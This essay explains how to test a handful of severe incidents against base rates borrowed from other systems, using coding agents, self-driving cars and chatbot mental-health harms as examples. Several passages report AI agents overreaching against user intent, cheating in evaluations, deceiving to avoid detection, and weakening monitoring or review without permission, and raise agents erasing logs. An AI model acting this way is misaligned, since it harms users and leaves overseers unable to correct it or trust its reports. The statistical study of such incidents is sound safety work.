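# Testing a few severe AI incidents against base rates borrowed from other systems

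## Counts, exposure and the borrowed rate

A new AI system's safety record is usually too short to judge it by, with few or no severe incidents. Analysts therefore often borrow a base rate. They take the frequency of similar incidents from a source with a longer record, such as human drivers or an earlier model, calculate how many incidents that frequency predicts for the new system, and compare the prediction with the actual number. People have argued this way about self-driving cars, about AI agents that operate computers on their own, and about chatbots and their users' mental health.

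In a hypothetical case, a company has a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. Over several years, the agent has destroyed a customer's data about once in every 100,000 runs. The company replaces it with a new agent, which destroys one customer's data in its first 50,000 runs. The company wants to know whether the new agent is more likely to destroy data than the old one.

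At the old rate, 50,000 runs should produce half an incident on average. If many companies each ran such an agent 50,000 times, about 61% would see no incident, 30% exactly one, and 9% two or more. So even if the new agent is exactly as safe as the old one, there is a 39% chance of at least one incident. The company has no good reason yet to think that the new agent is less safe.

The *target deployment* is the system and setting whose incidents are under test, here the new agent as its customers use it. The *reference population* is the source of the base rate, here the old agent's runs. *Exposure*, E, is the amount of opportunity for harm in the target deployment. Here it is 50,000 runs, and elsewhere it may be miles, conversations or person-years (one person followed for a year, or twelve people for a month each). The *borrowed rate*, r, is the number of incidents per unit of exposure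 in the reference population, here 1 in 100,000. The *expected count*, λ (lambda), is the number of incidents predicted for the target deployment, here 0.5. The *observed count*, k, is the number recorded there, here 1.

Analysts borrow rates from other systems because severe harms are rare and new systems have little history. The new agent had one incident in 50,000 runs, which is twice the old rate, but an estimate based on a single incident isn't worth much. With no incidents the estimate would have been zero, and with two it would have been four times the old rate. At the old rate, the company would need about a million runs to collect even ten incidents, and by then it may well have replaced the agent again.

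### The Poisson distribution

The percentages above come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare events when one knows only their average number. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson published it in 1837, in a work on wrongful convictions. The formula is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). With λ = 0.5, the probability of no incident is e^(−0.5), or 0.607, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.607, or 0.393.

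If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 50,000 runs unharmed is 0.99999^50,000, or 0.60653, which matches the Poisson value e^(−0.5) to five decimal places. The Poisson formula is convenient because it depends only on λ, which is 0.5 here. Driving half a million miles at a rate of one crash per million miles also gives a λ of 0.5, so the probabilities are the same as for the coding agent.

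The formula holds under three conditions. First, the incidents have to be independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another. A single flaw that sets off many agents at once violates this condition. Second, the rate has to stay constant. A steady mixture of easy and dangerous runs is fine, but if the company swaps the model or removes a safeguard halfway through, the old rate no longer applies to the second half. Third, the analyst has to know the exposure. If the true number of runs could be anywhere from 25,000 to 100,000, the chance of at least one incident could be anywhere from 22% to 63%. In 1898 Ladislaus Bortkiewicz showed that deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army followed the distribution closely, but AI incidents often fit these conditions less well.

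Statisticians call the 39% a *p-value*, the probability of a count at least as extreme as the observed one if the expected count is right. By convention, many researchers start to doubt the expected count once the p-value falls below 5%. In the invented case that would take three incidents, since two or more have a 9% chance and three or more have a 1.4% chance. The 39% is not the probability that the new agent is as safe as the old one, which would depend on what one believed about the agent beforehand. A high p-value also doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

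A *95% interval* is the range of rates that fit reasonably well with the observed count, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time over many uses. For one incident in 50,000 runs, the standard calculation gives a range from about 1 in 2 million runs to about 1 in 9,000. That range includes the old agent's rate of 1 in 100,000, along with rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

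### The transfer step and the test step

Every argument from a borrowed rate contains two steps. The *transfer step* turns the reference population's rate into a prediction for the target deployment:

λ = f × r × E

Multiplying the borrowed rate by the *transfer factor*, f, gives the correct rate for the target deployment. If f = 1, the borrowed rate applies unchanged. The *test step* then compares k with λ using a *consistency test*, which calculates the probability of a count at least as extreme as k if the expected count were λ.

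The invented case rests on an unstated assumption that f = 1. Suppose the company learns that the old agent's customers all let it write to their live databases, while only a tenth of the new agent's runs have that permission. An agent needs that permission to wipe a database, so f should be about 0.1. The expected count falls to 0.05 and the chance of at least one incident falls to 4.9%, which puts the single incident just under the conventional 5% threshold for suspicion. If customers instead trust the new agent with jobs five times as risky, the expected count is 2.5, the chance of at least one incident is 92%, and one incident is fewer than the company should have expected.

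The arithmetic in the test step was correct each time, and anyone with a calculator can check it. The transfer step depends on facts about permissions, customers and tasks, and on a judgement about which of them matter. A low p-value is evidence against the combined assumptions about f, r, E and the Poisson conditions. An analyst who gets 4.9% might conclude that the new agent is more dangerous than the old one, or that f was never as low as 0.1, but can't tell from the test which is true.

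### The denominator problem

Both steps need an exposure figure, and for most AI systems nobody has published one. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, calls this the denominator problem. A rate is the count of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm (the denominator), and Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the count alone is impossible to interpret. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use.

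METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases so far in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Here k = 44, but there is no λ to compare it with, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from.

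The 44 incidents came from three kinds of source. Eighteen arose in METR's own capability evaluations. METR judged more than 100 solutions there to be cheating and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review, so the count of 18 depends heavily on METR's judgment of what was interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search for incidents described in enough detail. Of those, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about a new model, and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have documented more incidents, so the difference doesn't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The last two incidents came anonymously from companies.

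METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. This is a problem of *ascertainment*, the process by which people notice, classify and record incidents. It is somewhat reassuring that none of the 44 cases in the catalogue involves an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, but the catalogue would tend to miss an agent that had erased the evidence.

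METR began the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a voluntary pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and could redact or anonymise what it had shared. METR probably could not have got access without these terms, but a company with an embarrassing record would have had the most reason to use them.

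Much bigger counts have the same defect. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, according to *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). The incidents came from both internal testing and real use, and included failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Mills adds that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be a rate of 5% in 400,000 runs, but 0.1% in 20 million. The count is alarming either way, but a reader can't work out the rate without knowing the number of runs.

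### Choosing a unit of exposure

Even someone with full access to a company's logs has to decide what to count as exposure, and each choice yields a different rate from the same set of harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which is the right idea but leaves the choice of unit open. For cars, miles driven work well. For deepfakes, as Santoro notes, the denominator might be the number of fake files generated, people who see them, or settings in which they could do damage. In a hospital, it might be the number of AI model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informed, or patient encounters in which a model was active.

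The choice of unit can change the result of a test. In the coding agent example with f = 1, the expected count is 0.5 when exposure is measured in runs. Suppose the old agent's runs lasted six minutes on average and the new agent's runs last an hour. The old agent then caused one incident in 10,000 hours, and the new agent has worked for 50,000 hours, so the expected count based on hours is 5. The chance of seeing one incident or fewer would then be only 4%. The new agent's record, unremarkable when exposure is measured in runs, therefore looks surprisingly good in hours. The better unit depends on whether the danger comes with each new task or builds up as the agent works, which the incident count can't show.

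Accounting for exposure can also reverse a trend. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations grew by a much smaller factor, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total number of support-seeking conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to about 33%.

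These estimates are rough. The fall in the harmful share comes from figures that OpenAI published about its own models, and the paper assumes that they hold for every other chatbot, which amounts to borrowing a rate with f = 1. The paper's uncertainty model gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

Self-driving cars allow a check on whether news-based lists would be enough on their own if they were long enough, because California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with the state's mandatory reports. The database entries lagged by 170 days on average. The paper also uses statistical models to sort each record into phases, such as rare occurrence or rapid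 expansion. In the conference version, agreement between the phases inferred from the two sources was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data were better than the models at spotting when the situation had changed, but their judgments are still far from a rate that an analyst could put into a formula.

The borrowed rate should come from a sample in which somebody looked at every case, including the uneventful ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents at work, drawn from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own internal traffic. It found that agents had severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. The definition of "severe" is debatable, and SWE-chat users may not resemble other users, but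 a company with 1,000 sessions of its own can use this rate to calculate an expected count of 19 if f = 1, then check its sessions against that count.

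## What zero incidents can rule out

Suppose the company's new coding agent had destroyed nothing in its first 50,000 runs. A rate of zero fits this record best, but the record doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because many other rates fit it too. If the new agent had the old agent's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have a 61% chance of a clean record this long. At three times that rate, the chance would still be 22%. At ten times, it would be 0.7%, so the company can reasonably rule out a rate that high.

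### The rule of three

By convention, analysts draw the line at the rate where a clean record would have only a 5% chance. The Poisson probability of no incidents is e^(−λ), so:

e^(−λ) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3

After zero incidents in E units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the expected count is about 3, so the bound on the rate is about 3/E. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 50,000 runs without an incident, the bound is about 1 in 17,000, or six times the old agent's rate.

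James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule well known among doctors with a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 3%. The rule is a good approximation for more than about 30 patients. For ten patients it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

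The same calculation limits what a clean record can show about a borrowed rate. The p-value for zero incidents is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of incidents, so it drops to 5% only when λ reaches 3. The company would need 300,000 clean runs to reject the hypothesis that the new agent is as dangerous as the old one. Even an agent with half the old rate would complete 300,000 runs without an incident only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the old rate would do so 74% of the time.

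### Two driving records

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of this kind. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Their formula for the number of clean miles is:

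n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level, here 0.95, and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, here 0.9999999891. The answer is 275 million miles without a death, and dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, with no deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so ordinary drivers would also have had a 98.6% chance of killing nobody. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

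The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, and it holds only if the human rate is known exactly. Cars 20% safer than human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths on average over that distance, with only a 9% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years to drive.

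Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in June on more than 5.4 million miles driven in Atlanta. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Waymo's cars had none. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had a 30% chance of no such crashes (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo would need about 13.5 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash to rule out the human rate from this count alone.

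Waymo doesn't claim that zero serious crashes in Atlanta could rule out the human rate. The Atlanta results it calls statistically significant are for more common events: 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Across the five areas it analysed, including Atlanta, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. If that figure holds in Atlanta, the chance of having none there was 93%, about three times the chance at the human rate, so the zero is still some evidence that Waymo has a lower rate.

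### Incidents that nobody noticed

The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every incident. If people notice only a share d of them, the expected number of noticed incidents is d × λ, and the upper bound becomes:

3 / (dE)

The company's 300,000 clean runs would rule out only rates above 1 in 50,000 if d = 0.5, and only rates above 1 in 10,000 if d = 0.1.

For fatal car crashes, d is close to 1. For AI agents it may be much lower, since some of their incidents have been discovered only after months. It may also be lowest for the worst incidents, such as those in which an agent erases its logs.

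A company can estimate d by planting fake incidents and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 20 out of 20, they could still be missing up to 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three. They may miss a larger share of real incidents if the planted ones are easier to spot.

Poor detection does less damage when it affects both sides of a comparison equally. If the company noticed half of the old agent's disasters and half of the new one's, it can compare the two noticed rates directly. If detection differs, that comparison can mislead. Kalra and Paddock give a human crash rate of 190 per 100 million miles for reported crashes, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. A self-driving fleet that logs every crash would need 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that it is safer than the reported rate, but only about 0.8 million to show that it is safer than the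 estimated true rate.

### The empty-tail artifact

An experiment with too little exposure to a rare event can produce what looks like a finding. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, calls this the *empty-tail artifact*. Mao had three small language models call a software tool repeatedly, made the tool fail at random at rates from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000, and measured how much the models wrote about each failure. Mao predicted that the explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse once failures were so rare that the models treated them as noise.

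Each rate had 30 cells (combinations of model and experimental condition), with 50 trials per cell at the rarer rates. At the three rarest rates, none of the 90 cells contained a failure. The models therefore had nothing to explain, which looked like the predicted collapse on a graph. The chance of no failure in 50 trials is 95.1% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 97.5% at 1 in 2,000 and 99.5% at 1 in 10,000. When Mao reran those cells with one guaranteed failure in each, the models that had to explain a failure immediately wrote 17 to 19 words on average, which was below the peak of 28 but not a collapse.

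The 90 cells without failures contain 4,500 trials, but they probably provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent trials. Mao used the same random seed for every cell at a given rate, so the 30 cells at each rate probably all followed a single schedule of failures. In that case the experiment had three independent sequences of 50 trials, and a 92% chance of no failures. If the cells had been independent, the expected number of failures would have been 2.4, and the chance of seeing none would have been only 9%.

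Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding nothing. The tester may learn even less if those 1,000 runs use near-copies of one prompt.

### Starting from a prior

The rule of three doesn't use what people knew before the first run. Bayesian statisticians include that knowledge by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what they believe about the rate, and updating it with the record.

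A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for the rate of Poisson counts. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work roughly as if the analyst had already seen *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure, so the average rate under the prior is *a*/*b*. After *E* more units with no incidents, *a* stays the same, *b* becomes *b* + *E*, and the average falls to *a*/(*b* + *E*).

Here are four priors for the coding agent, each updated by the same 50,000 clean runs:

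| Prior | Average rate afterwards | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: every rate equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Jeffreys, a standard prior for expressing ignorance (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Weak belief in the old rate (a = 1, b = 100,000) | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Strong belief in the old rate (a = 10, b = 1,000,000) | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 67,000 |

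The flat prior reproduces the rule of three. Both it and the Jeffreys prior are meant to express ignorance, but the average rates they give differ by a factor of two. With the strong prior, the clean record barely changes the result. With the weak prior, it raises the probability that the new agent's incident rate is below the old rate from 63% to 78%. The company wanted a probability of this kind, which a p-value can't provide, but its reliability depends on the prior.

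*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using an informative prior, partly because priors that express ignorance can conflict with each other. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For example, if the company treated the coding agent's upper bound of 1 in 17,000 as its estimate, it would go back to the old agent, although the new one has caused no incidents.

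Upper bounds also become too cautious when they are added together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the company worries about ten kinds of disaster and has seen none of them. Each kind has an upper bound of 3/E, so the ten bounds add up to 30/E. But the company can also count all ten kinds as one category with zero events, which gives a bound of 3/E for all ten together.

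### The worst prior that fits

Few people can honestly specify a whole probability distribution for a rate they have never observed. Lorenzo Strigini and others at City, University of London, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

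Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to RAND's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Before any road testing, their assessor has some confidence that a self-driving car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tyres burst and engines fail.

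When a test records no incidents, the worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. It assigns the assessor's confidence that the car meets the engineering goal to exactly that goal, and the remaining probability to a rate just above the human one, because cars at that rate are the most likely of the too-dangerous cars to pass the test by luck.

To reach 95% confidence that the car is safe enough, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. One who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A clean record is about e^λ times as likely for the very safe car as for one at the human rate, where λ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate. This factor reaches 2.1 when λ is about 0.75, or after 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, compared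 with RAND's figure of 275 million.

The saving of 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior. Being 90% sure beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver already assumes most of the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify thoroughly. They also show that, given only these beliefs, no amount of incident-free driving can justify claiming that the car is safer than the goal.

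The same paper calculates how doubts about transfer affect the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in the second city, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million clean miles there, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than the first city's requirement because the assessor now has only a belief about how the two cities compare, not a direct belief that the car meets the goal in the second city.

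The most pessimistic prior depends on the question. The prior that is most pessimistic about whether the rate is below some limit may not be the most pessimistic about the average rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other leads to overconfidence. The level of detail in the records can matter too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Whether the records would distinguish these two errors doesn't matter while the monitor has made none, but after a single error, records that lump them together can make the monitor look safer than the assessor's beliefs justify.

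### Rates too low to demonstrate

Civil aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this from a clean record would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by a thousand aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could demonstrate rates like this for complex software. Failure-free testing would take too long, and other evidence, such as good engineering practice or models of how reliability improves with debugging, was also limited. They found that combining the evidence helped, but still could not establish such low rates.

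Under the flat prior, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. For a 95% chance of getting through the next 1,000, it would need to have already run for 19,000 hours without failure. An assessor who is confident about a period much longer than the record must be getting most of that confidence from something other than the record.

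The engineers behind IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognised the same difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Regulators have mostly avoided it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed good practice, rather than asking for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical testing, but the systems tested usually have less extreme reliability targets because a power plant has several layers of protection.

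Bishop and colleagues argue that a decision-maker may not need to know that a rate is below one in a billion, only that the next year will probably pass without an accident. They propose *bootstrapping*, in which a small fleet operates first and its clean record can then justify a larger fleet or a longer period.

The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and assumes the worst about everything else. If that probability is 92%, a year without incidents in a fixed fleet supports 95% confidence in five more years without incidents. If it is 50%, the same year supports 95% confidence in only about ten more weeks without incidents.

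A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster, because each future month contains more driving. With the same 92%, and vehicles joining at a steady rate from the start, one year without incidents supports confidence about the next year and a half or so. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to 10 months before recovering. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, the period never falls below about 15 months.

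A high probability of no dangerous faults may be plausible for a factory crane or a metro train with a simple safety monitor. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for cars on public roads, and it would be harder still to defend for a language model. The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same, or someone has to show that each change leaves the system at least as safe, but AI developers often replace their models within months.

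Even where the method applies, a single accident reduces the confidence to zero. The calculation's only assumption in the system's favour was that it might have no faults, and an accident proves that it has one.

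## Testing one incident or a few

One incident proves that the new coding agent's rate is above zero, but nearly any positive rate is still possible. The company wants to know whether the old agent's rate could explain the incident, so it now has to ask how low the new agent's rate could be, as well as how high.

### The exact test and its interval

To judge whether k incidents are too many, an analyst calculates the probability of k or more when the expected count is λ. That is 1 minus the probability of every smaller count:

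P(X ≥ k | λ) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

For one incident, the p-value is 1 − e^(−λ), and for two it is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). Statisticians call this test exact because it uses Poisson probabilities directly. A common shortcut subtracts the expected count λ from the observed count k, divides by √λ, and looks up the result on a bell curve. The shortcut works for large counts but is badly wrong for small ones. For one incident when the expected count is 0.035, the exact p-value is 3.4%, while the shortcut gives about 1 in 8 million.

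Running the test backwards gives an interval. The lower limit is the expected count at which k or more incidents would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is the one at which k or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. Frank Garwood published this interval in 1936, and software computes it from the chi-square distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends on a number called its degrees of freedom:

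lower limit = ½ × χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper limit = ½ × χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. For k = 1 the two values are 0.051 and 11.14, so the limits are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by the exposure turns them into rates. Zieliński (2021), in *The shortest confidence interval for Poisson mean*, tabulates the limits for many counts. Four of them follow, with the rates they would imply for the coding agent's 50,000 runs:

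| Incidents | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Implied rates in 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 220 | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 30 | 1 in 206,000 to 1 in 6,900 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14 | 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 4 | 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 2,700 |

With one incident, the true rate could be almost six times the observed rate or one fortieth of it. A second incident raises the upper limit by only 30% but multiplies the lower limit by nearly ten. Showing that a system is worse than its reference population depends on the lower limit, so the second incident is much more informative than the first. With three incidents, the interval no longer includes the old agent's rate of 1 in 100,000.

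Garwood's intervals are wider than necessary. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, explains that they join two one-sided tests and so capture the true value more than 95% of the time. Porter still recommends them, partly because they give sensible p-values. Zieliński prefers the shortest possible interval, especially for small counts. For one incident, the shortest interval runs from 0 to 4.74. It is useless for this purpose because it starts at zero, so a single incident could never count against a borrowed rate, however low.

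### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at her phone.

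Uber's self-driving cars had driven about 3 million miles before the crash that killed one person, according to Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018). Extrapolating from earlier figures gives a similar total of about 2.8 million. Uber had passed 1 million miles a year after it began offering rides in Pittsburgh in 2016, according to TTNews' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*, and Streetsblog USA (2018), citing Forbes, reported that it was adding a million every 100 days. To judge whether one death was too many for that distance, we can compare it with the record of human drivers in the United States, who covered about 86 million miles per death in 2016, or 1.16 deaths per 100 million miles.

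The expected count is therefore 3/86, or 0.035, and the probability of at least one death is 1 − e^(−0.035), or 3.4%. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that Uber's cars were as safe as human drivers. The exact mileage hardly matters, since any total below 4.4 million miles gives the same result.

The 95% Garwood interval runs from one death in 118 million miles to one in 540,000. This range includes the human rate, so the interval doesn't rule that rate out, while a one-sided test at the 5% level does. The two results are compatible because the interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail, and the test's p-value of 3.4% lies between 2.5% and 5%.

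Other reasonable methods also give different answers. Porter describes a two-sided method, which Theodore Sterne proposed for a related distribution, that accepts the most probable counts until their total probability reaches 95%. At the human rate, zero deaths has a probability of 96.6%, so a single death is enough to reject that rate. The *mid-p* method counts only half the probability of the observed count, and would reduce Uber's p-value to 1.7%. When reasonable methods give different answers, the evidence is borderline, and an analyst who picks the method after seeing the result can get either answer.

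Experts made worse mistakes at the time. Three days after the crash, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, an email thread among safety engineers, Brian Smith (2018) compared the death with the 485,000 miles that driverless cars had covered in California in 2017. Those miles excluded Arizona, where the death happened. Smith suspected that one death was too few for a reliable rate. Peter Bishop (2018) replied in the same thread that one could reject the human rate with 99.998% confidence, and a rate below one death per million miles with 91% confidence.

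Bishop's percentages match the probabilities of one death *or fewer* in 485,000 miles, which would have been the right confidence levels after two deaths. After one death, the test should use the probability of one *or more*. Over the same mileage, that is 0.6% at the human rate and 38% at one death per million miles, so the confidence levels should have been 99.4% and 62%. The first conclusion still holds, but 62% is far too low to support the second.

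The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2018), in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, wrote that the death "may not tell us much statistically, but neither is it reassuring". That is about right for a p-value of 3.4%, and there are reasons to think this figure is less reliable than it looks.

### Choosing the group after the event

Waymo was also testing self-driving cars. It had driven 4 million miles on public roads by November 2017 and 8 million by the following July, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s Autonomous Cars Have Driven 8 Million Miles on Public Roads*. Adding the first 4 million to Uber's 3 million raises the expected count to 0.081 and the p-value to 7.8%. If Waymo drove at a steady pace between the two dates, it had about 6 million miles by the time of the crash, and the p-value is about 10%. With Waymo's miles included, the same death looks compatible with the human rate.

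The right total depends on why the analyst chose to examine Uber. Someone who had decided in 2017 to monitor only Uber could reasonably leave out Waymo's miles, because they provide no information about Uber's software. But most people examined Uber's record because its car had killed someone, and they would have tested Waymo instead if Waymo's car had done so.

Suppose ten companies each drive 3 million miles, all exactly as safely as human drivers. Each company has a 3.4% chance of a death, but the chance that at least one of them has a death is about 30%. An analyst who tests a company only after it has a death will always find a p-value of 3.4%, and so will always reject the human rate, even though it is true of all ten companies.

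This is the *Texas sharpshooter fallacy*, named after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. The problem is familiar in cancer cluster studies. Sanderson and Smith (2025), in *ICBM community cancer registry analysis*, counted cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma among officers who had operated nuclear missiles from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. They chose this cancer partly because the media had reported a seemingly high number of cases, and this base because of the number of cases there.

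Over the full period from 1962 to 2022, there were 18 cases, compared with about 30 expected from national rates (p = 99%). Counting from 1980 gave 15 cases against 10 expected (p = 9%), counting from 1990 gave 12 against 4.4 (p = 0.2%), and counting from 2000 gave 8 against 1.7 (p = 0.04%). A reader who saw only the result from 2000 would think the excess was almost certainly real.

Sanderson and Smith tested four periods, so they divided the 5% threshold by four, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*. The result for the latest period passes easily. But their correction doesn't account for the choice of cancer or base. There are three active missile bases, and if 20 kinds of cancer might have attracted attention, there were 240 possible tests across the four periods. The threshold would then be 0.02%, and the result would fail. That threshold may be too strict because the periods overlap.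 A real hazard could still explain the cases. However, the registry was voluntary, so families of older veterans may have reported fewer cases, which would create a rising trend by itself.

An analyst can also fit the test to the incident by narrowing the kind of event counted. Crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate, and roughly one in six were pedestrians. If the analyst counts only pedestrian deaths because Herzberg was a pedestrian, the expected count for Uber falls to about 0.006 and the p-value to 0.6%. Counting only pedestrians killed outside crosswalks at night would lower the p-value further, even though the death is the same.

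### When the incident ends the record

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and didn't resume them for nine months (Sherman 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*). Its record of 3 million miles therefore ended with a death, which complicates any estimate of the rate of fatal crashes.

The obvious estimate is one death per 3 million miles, or 29 times the human rate. If many fleets with the same true rate each drove until their first death, each fleet's estimate would be 1/T, where T is the number of miles it covered. The estimate would be too high for 63% of the fleets, because their first death would come sooner than the average distance between deaths. It would be more than ten times too high for about 10% of them. The average of the estimates would be infinite, because very early deaths produce enormous estimates that the low ones can't offset.

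The bias shrinks as incidents accumulate. When a record ends at the kth incident, the estimate k/T is on average k/(k − 1) times the true rate, or twice the true rate for two incidents and 1.5 times for three. Using (k − 1)/T instead removes the bias. For a single incident this gives a rate of zero, which can't be right either, so a record that ends at its first incident can't provide a useful estimate of the rate.

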